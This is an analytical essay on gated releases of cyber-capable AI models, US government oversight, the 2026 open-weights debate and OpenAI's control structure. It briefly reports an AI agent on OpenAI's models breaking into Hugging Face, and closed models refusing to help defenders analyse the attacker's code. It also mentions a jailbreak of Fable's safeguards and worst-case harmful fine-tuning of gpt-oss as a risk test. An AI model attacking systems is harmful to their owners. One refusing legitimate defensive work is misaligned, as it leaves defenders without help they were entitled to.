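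Mythos was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic thought it could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the error.

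Anyone who finds such a flaw can either repair it or use it to break in. Repairs take time because someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and install it on the affected computers, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Publishing the weights would have given attackers the model on the same day. The head start would not last long. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards.

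The software developer Simon Willison, who has no part in the project, found the reasoning persuasive (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). By Anthropic's own count, the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June. The count doesn't show how many were repaired, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck.

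Anthropic alone decided who got access to Mythos. It looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of those it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Neither announcement describes a way for organisations that Anthropic left out to appeal. They could only ask again, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. About 200 organisations had Mythos, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work.

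### How access to Mythos widened

Anthropic's posts, together with The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) and the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
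| Second week of June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners; the public could use its sister model, Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies; Fable 5 returned days later |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

The interruption in June resulted from a Commerce Department export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in any detail.

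Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with attacks. Its staff reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company disputed the order but obeyed it, and customers who were not involved in the dispute lost access to the models. Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

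By October, Anthropic had still not released a Mythos model to the general public. It had instead released Fable 5, whose safeguards were so strict that many users complained. In April, Anthropic had made wide release of Mythos-class models conditional on better safeguards, but it had not set a date.

### Altman's objection

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed Mythos in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast. Altman publicly criticized Anthropic for marketing by fear, and said that fear could be used to justify keeping AI in few hands. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him calling it "clearly incredible marketing" to tell people, "We have built a bomb."

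Even an accurate warning about a model's dangers can help sell it, because a bank's security department may well think a model that its maker describes as too dangerous for the public is worth a high price. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. OpenAI later charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

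But the danger was real, not a marketing invention. The maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had patched the flaws described above, and OpenAI soon treated its own model of similar ability with similar caution. Altman himself had also used frightening language about AI. *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, notes that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

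His complaint about concentration in a few hands has more merit. In April, roughly 50 organisations had the model, and the best known were already among the most powerful companies in the world. Because Anthropic withheld the whole model, people with no interest in hacking could not benefit from its other uses, which the company itself called "myriad". The public release of Fable 5 in June partly addressed this complaint, until the export order made that model unavailable as well.

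### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American code-breaking and electronic eavesdropping, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

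The agencies were to design a voluntary arrangement for those models. Under its main provisions, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The text puts the 30 days before the release to partners, though press accounts often describe them as coming before the public release. It sets no limit on how long the public might have to wait after the partners get access.

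The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance clearance for AI models. It leaves intact departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such powers against Anthropic ten days later. Under a final clause, nobody can sue the government on the ground that officials departed from the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), concluded that the framework was voluntary in form but set up a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

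### GPT-5.6

None of that was in place when OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to begin with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman told employees in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

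The preview began on 26 June and covered all three versions of GPT-5.6: the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. According to TechTrenches' commentary *Dario Altman*, roughly twenty organisations received access after the government approved each one individually. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) confirms the number and the approval, and adds that OpenAI had expected a staggered launch but not a customer-by-customer review.

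OpenAI described the arrangement more gently, writing in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which had asked it to limit the preview. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that it submitted names and officials gave feedback. These versions are compatible if OpenAI would not have supplied a customer officials objected to, and in that case "approval" is a fair word. OpenAI did not publish the names, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) noted that the government's criteria were unclear.

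The release was restricted partly because government officials worried about attacks on public and military infrastructure, and wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could get the model. OpenAI judged that Sol had not reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Even so, OpenAI wrote that such tests cannot foresee every use, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for the phased release.

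The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given a green light. A White House official rejected that term and said no such permission was "required or granted".

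OpenAI could legally have refused, but Anthropic had just lost two models overnight to a compulsory order, so refusing would have been very risky. OpenAI objected publicly instead, writing that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. Businesses that were not among the twenty had even fewer options, since they did not know the criteria and had nowhere to appeal.

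### Unpublished weaknesses in encryption

While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies also separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet payments and messages private. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

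Anthropic had been more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, explained new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the December weaknesses apparently did, so it is reasonable to keep them secret while organisations replace the vulnerable systems.

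Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether all three companies had complied. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. No source gives an end date for these measures.

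The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if officials classified it. The companies also expressed reservations in their statement, which endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

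Altman was more accommodating. On a podcast broadcast the next day, he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it, and said that officials had "correctly" claimed the right to decide "who sees what when". In July he had said that trading liberty for safety was always a loss in the long term, but here he accepted such a trade, with a government agency in charge of it.

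### Whether OpenAI does what it condemns

TechTrenches argues that Altman and Amodei both got the system they had asked for, in which releasing a frontier model requires permission that a giant company can get but a free project cannot. The post is wrong that Altman's model went "behind the gate first". Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April and lost both its newest models two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview. GPT-5.6 is also a weak example of hypocrisy, because OpenAI limited the model at someone else's request, publicly said it disliked doing so, and released it to the public within two weeks.

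The critics have a better case with OpenAI's specialised security models. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that in May the company offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI vetted the applicants itself. A source put the model's abilities roughly on a par with those of Mythos. OpenAI took a similar approach after the interview, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In September it announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would at first go only to trusted testers.

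In April and May, ordinary customers could use GPT-5.5 with its guardrails on, but not Mythos Preview. Anthropic adopted OpenAI's two-level arrangement in June, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved partners. From then on, Altman could hardly object to the principle of Anthropic's policy without objecting to OpenAI's, though he could still object to how narrowly Anthropic limited access or how much it charged.

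The defence of OpenAI is that a short delay under government supervision differs from a company keeping a model to itself. The defence is strong on the length of the GPT-5.6 delay, because twenty companies could hardly entrench themselves in thirteen days, while the Glasswing partners had Mythos for months. It is weaker for the specialised security models, for which OpenAI gave vetted users continuing privileges.

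Government supervision is a more doubtful advantage. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a dangerous technology, but that claim is strongest when outsiders can see the rules and contest decisions. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said publicly that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, Roytburg and Nolan reported. Critics warned them that such a system would let officials favour one company over another.

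The government was already treating the two companies differently. On 22 June, while Anthropic was still under the export order, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why one company could proceed and the other could not, and neither the White House nor OpenAI answered its questions. The decision may have had a good technical basis, such as tighter vetting of OpenAI's users, but outsiders could not check.

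The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warned in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in both a few companies and a few American agencies, while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. In his July warning, Altman named only people and companies.

OpenAI had presented the GPT-5.6 arrangement as a stopgap until the government had a repeatable process. VandeHei reported that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He thought the cooperation over encryption was sensible but compared the wider practice to "a secret regulatory regime".

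## The open-weights letter and OpenAI's closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose who used Mythos and GPT-5.6 only because they had kept the models' weights private. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can easily control who uses it. On 24 July 2026, the day before Altman's interview came out, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter asking the US government to leave developers free to publish weights. OpenAI was not an original signatory but signed almost immediately, while continuing to sell closed models.

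### What the signatories wanted

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* is a three-page letter whose signatories wanted the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. They also asked it to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter came out four days after reports of a new push to ban Chinese models, but it does not mention China, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

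The letter's economic argument was close to Altman's warning. A university or a small business can build on a published model without training its own or paying frontier prices for routine work. Several companies can adapt and host the same model, so they have to compete for customers. Microsoft and the other signatories expected this to keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Customers could also keep whatever they had taught a model, so they could leave a supplier without starting again.

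The argument about security was more contentious. The signatories conceded that modified copies of a published model are hard to trace, but they wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They added that thieves can also breach closed models, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

A recent incident supported them. After the agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, safeguards meant to stop attackers led American closed models to refuse to analyse the attacker's code. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions instead, as The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* recounts. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model whose maker cannot refuse them. But attackers can download the same model, so the incident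 doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

Many signatories also had something to gain. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, while Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models. The AI Daily Brief's *Big Tech Unites for Open Source AI* (2026) relayed a more specific explanation from Steve Hou of the firm Silicon Data. He suspected that the signatories feared the government more than they feared the leading laboratories, because a ban on Chinese models would cement the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic before American open models had a chance to develop. That motive is self-interested, but it also includes a concern about a few companies controlling AI.

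### The defence of distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, takes much less computing power than training from scratch. The signatories called it a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and warned policymakers not to confuse it with theft. Willison thought this passage was the one surprising part of the letter. The letter appeared in the same week as the White House's accusation against Moonshot.

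The signatories described "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern, to be handled through targeted legal and commercial rules, but they did not explain what makes distillation unlawful. It might be the use of false accounts, a breach of the service's terms or the scale of the copying, and a rule based on each would apply to different developers.

A broad rule against distillation could have much of the effect of a ban on open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported warnings from advocates of open models that treating distillation as intellectual-property theft could restrict even independently developed models. Their developers might struggle to prove that the training data contained no output from a rival's model.

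### When OpenAI signed

Axios's survey of the July manifestos included OpenAI among the companies that Huang rallied to sign the letter, while The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* describes OpenAI as absent from it. The accounts conflict because the letter has two lists of signatories. The original list has 25 names, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and Y Combinator, the firm Altman used to run, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The later list on Microsoft's website, which had more than 270 names by 3 August, includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic.

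OpenAI was missing from the letter for a day or two at most. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, while The AI Daily Brief said OpenAI signed late on Friday night, after a wave of criticism. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* described the signing as quiet. According to The AI Daily Brief, Altman had already replied to Huang's post within about half an hour, saying he was "glad to see" the letter and wanted America to win in both open-source and proprietary models.

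OpenAI's position had been less clear earlier that week. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework, which the company had not described in detail. On 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists, "We really believe in access," but did not directly oppose a ban, according to Fortune (2026).

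The sequence suggests that public pressure led OpenAI to sign sooner. Altman had presumably recorded the interview before OpenAI joined, so the sequence is not good evidence that he invented his concern about control by a few to justify signing. The AI Daily Brief made a similar point, citing the contrast he drew in the podcast between AI authoritarianism and liberty.

Signing required little of OpenAI, because the letter is a request to the government and no signatory promised to publish a model. Huang wrote that the world needed both "frontier closed models and frontier open models". OpenAI could sincerely oppose a ban on other companies' open weights while keeping its own models closed.

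### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic still had not signed the letter when Amodei published "Our position on open-weights models" on 27 July. David Sacks and other critics had accused the company of using safety as a cover for protecting its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him most.

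He mainly feared that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thought it hardly mattered whether such a government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services.

His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their makers did not intend. He thought open weights increased these risks because developers can hardly monitor their use or enforce safeguards. But legitimate American businesses were unlikely to launch such attacks, so a ban on business use would not stop the attackers. He acknowledged that the ban would shield American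 AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

Amodei proposed three other measures:

- America should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. He argued that China could not otherwise train models stronger than America's, because it makes few such chips itself.
- The government should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier despite the shortage of chips.
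- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A team that finds a software flaw with AI can often fix it within days. But he worried that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus using widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production.

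This is a good objection to the letter, whose examples come almost entirely from software. The signatories' point about shared scrutiny does not help much if the remedy is a vaccine that companies must manufacture and doctors must administer.

The same mandatory test would be harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one. If a closed model can help to design a pathogen, its developer may still be able to release it with filters and monitoring. An open model has to remain safe after a stranger has removed its filters, so above a certain level of ability it might never pass. Sacks predicted that opponents of open source would deny wanting a ban but achieve the same effect by limiting who could use open models, how powerful they could be and whether users could remove the guardrails. Amodei answered that tests, not assumptions, should settle whether open models are more dangerous. He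 also pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warned that restrictions might favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. Amodei conceded part of this, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because it was in China's interest too.

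The Next Web attributed to Amodei the view that frontier models should stay with "a small number of accountable labs", which is close to what Altman said he feared. Amodei did not argue for that in his reply. Chip controls and costly tests could still leave frontier models with a few labs, but compulsory tests would also let outsiders check those labs. In Massachusetts, Anthropic had accepted more outside scrutiny than OpenAI. It endorsed a version of a state bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports of the findings and penalties for companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a milder version without those provisions, Axios reported.

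### Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence"

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the opposite case in the Wall Street Journal the next day. He wanted everyone to have a personal form of superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. For him, the important question was not whether it would exist "but who will have access to it", the Washington Examiner reported. He rejected the idea that AI systems or a small group of experts should decide what was best for society. He argued that democracy and markets show that people do not share a single idea of the best life.

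Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". In cybersecurity, he wanted many people to have powerful systems so that no attacker would have a decisive advantage, and he cited the record of open-source software. He made an exception for biology, the danger Amodei had used as his main example. There, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate how companies released advanced models.

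In August Zuckerberg expanded the argument into a 6,500-word essay. In remarks quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, he said that most other laboratories built AI for companies and governments, so power would shift from individuals to large institutions if those laboratories led. He proposed giving each person an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about".

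An agent like that would know a great deal about its user, so it matters who runs it. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), an earlier statement of the idea, Zuckerberg emphasised Meta's ability to deliver technology "to billions of people across our products". He also wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Billions of people could then have superintelligence on Meta's terms. Meta partly addressed this problem in August by releasing Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a personal computer (Fortune, 2026). People who download it control their copy, but a model that small is unlikely to match what Meta can run in its data centres.

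### The charge against OpenAI

Politis contrasted Altman's fear of control by a single company with OpenAI's closed models. Axios wrote that he was "trying to occupy both sides" of the dispute over openness. Neither called him a hypocrite, but the letter OpenAI had signed could support harsher criticism. Its signatories objected to concentrating advanced AI behind "a small number of closed models", which leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", of which OpenAI is one.

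OpenAI's best models stayed closed after the interview. Wu (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, reported for the Chinese state agency Xinhua that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September for business customers in its "trusted access" programme. Developers and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to get access within days. Later that autumn OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, again as services.

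In OpenAI's favour, it had released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models in years. It trained them in a similar way to o4-mini, one of its closed reasoning models. Earlier that year, after the success of DeepSeek's open models, Altman had admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. But experts told Fortune (2025) that the release did not include OpenAI's "crown jewels", such as the training data and methods behind its most advanced models.

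Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers also retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for success at tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of biological risk.

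This was a careful way to decide whether to publish something that nobody can take back. Under it, OpenAI publishes weights only for models that remain fairly safe in the worst case, so its most capable models are the least likely to qualify. GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI could hardly publish that model's weights by its own standards. At that level, a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

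Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and later its chief scientist, wrote in a 2016 email that the "Open" in the company's name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had accepted this at the time, according to emails OpenAI published after Musk sued. OpenAI did not abandon a founding promise to publish everything, but under Sutskever's definition a company can be open while keeping all the control.

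### The 2022 email

Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, also made public an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. Willison (2026) posted its text on 20 July 2026, five days before the interview came out. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to do so before anyone else, including Stability AI, a rival that published its models. In general, he wrote, this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

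Giving a model away can weaken competitors. A start-up that hopes to sell a model of GPT-3's quality loses most of its customers once a comparable one is free. Without that revenue, it has trouble persuading investors to pay for a larger model. OpenAI would lose little, because it could keep selling a better model.

Other messages from 2022 support this. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes texts in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source plans did not go far enough to "really hurt stability". In one message, Mira Murati, another senior OpenAI executive, wanted both to "bring our tech to as many people as possible" and to improve the chance of "maintaining lead, reducing competition". She also objected to rushing out a release merely because Stability was planning one.

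Murati evidently saw no conflict between spreading OpenAI's technology and keeping OpenAI ahead. A company can want both, since people who adopt its tools may have less reason to try a newcomer's. Wide access is therefore not proof that a company has no wish to dominate.

The email is limited evidence about 2026. Companies routinely hope their products will discourage rivals, and Altman was presenting this as one benefit of a plan, not its sole purpose. OpenAI did not release gpt-oss until almost three years later, when DeepSeek and others were already well funded. The free model would also have been useful to the people who ran it, whatever OpenAI's reasons. But the email does show that Altman had considered an open release as a way to keep the number of serious competitors small.

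### The case for hosted access

OpenAI's best defence is that a cheap service can reach far more people than model weights they cannot run. Altman can pursue abundant, cheap AI for everyone without publishing weights, and most people who want to run an open model themselves have to settle for a weaker one. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and signed the letter, yet its 2026 report, *The State of Open Source AI*, found that the best open model for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top model on a widely used index of ability. Even the best one that fits on a single server was ten points behind. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to make it into working products.

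Closed models can also be cheaper. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent and charged $2 and $10 for it, less than most hosts had charged for Kimi K3 in July. In October OpenAI also began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide, who needed no hardware beyond a phone.

The other half of the defence is that OpenAI can still restrict or withdraw a closed model if something goes wrong. For a model like Astra, which can break into well-defended systems by itself, this is a good reason to keep the weights closed, at least until defenders have caught up.

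But people can also get cheap hosted access to open models, because many companies host them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different providers, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla. That count leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, so it does not show that open models have more users overall. When DeepSeek raised its list prices on 16 August, increasing the price of output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level, its customers could look for another host for the same weights, an option Astra's customers would not have.

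The defence also does not address the models OpenAI keeps for itself. According to Axios, an internal version of Astra had made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics more than a month before any customer could use the model. A company could give everyone cheap access to its second-best model and still have an advantage no outsider could match.

The danger of irreversible release does not justify withholding every older model either. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Once other companies have published equally capable models, OpenAI would add little danger by publishing its own, if it tested them as it tested gpt-oss. Users would gain models that OpenAI could not take away, though they would still depend on it for the newest ones. OpenAI might also gain in the way Altman described to his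 board in 2022, because a leader can use last year's model to undercut newcomers while it sells this year's.

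## Who controls OpenAI

Critics call Altman's warning ironic partly because OpenAI sells closed models and partly because he runs one of the few companies that could take the kind of control he described. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep anyone from gaining such control, but within two years they were accusing one another of seeking it.

### The founding aim

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, the laboratory Hassabis runs. The next year, in an email later disclosed in court, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk was more alarmed. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 message in which he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

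The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to enrich. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI (2024) later published a selection of the founders' emails. In one from November 2015, Altman explained how he wanted to guard against misuse. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board with two outsiders, and the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

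Under this plan, five people would have decided whether the world could have a dangerous technology. The founders objected to Google's control of AI, but their remedy was to put another small group in charge, which they presumably trusted more because it had no profits to protect.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

By 2017 the founders had worked out that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. They agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, then quarreled over who would run it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and that he would have about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

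On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk was afraid that Hassabis could create one, and they shared his fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

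They had doubts about Altman too. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with counterbalancing Musk, saying he had "stood his ground" on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the question.

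Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two days later, according to Transformer, the Musk associate Shivon Zilis recorded that Altman admitted he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. Musk left in February 2018. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, the struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive.

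OpenAI selected, redacted and published these emails to defend itself against Musk. Its summary stresses his demand for "absolute control" and passes over his promise that the control would fade. The doubts about Altman are more trustworthy in this respect, because OpenAI had nothing to gain by including them. They are still only doubts, and the email indicates that Altman favored restraint on the main question of 2017, which was whether one man should be able to control AGI.

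Brockman and Sutskever asked what the structure would let Musk do if he changed his mind, rather than relying on his good intentions. The same test can be applied to the company Altman now runs.

### The foundation and the company

OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit under a new name, is at the top. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors, Altman and seven others whom the company describes as independent, including the chair, Bret Taylor. OpenAI Group, which is below the foundation, develops and sells the models. It is a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests besides its shareholders'.

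The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that these shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell most of its assets.

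When the deal closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, the foundation 26%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, even though its stake was slightly larger than the foundation's. New investment may have changed these percentages since. Altman was reportedly not taking any shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

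The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, such as prices or partnerships, they may also consider profit.

These powers are substantial on paper, but they are weakened because almost the same people sit on both boards. At the start, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also a director of the company. OpenAI promised that one of those seven would leave the company's board within a year, which would still leave six of the eight foundation directors on both. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps choose the directors who supervise him, although he has only one vote in eight.

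The California memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duty to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

The safety committee's most specific power, halting a release, is poorly suited to the danger Altman described. It protects the public from a model that is unsafe to sell, but would do little about a company that kept its strongest model for itself.

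### What the attorneys general can do

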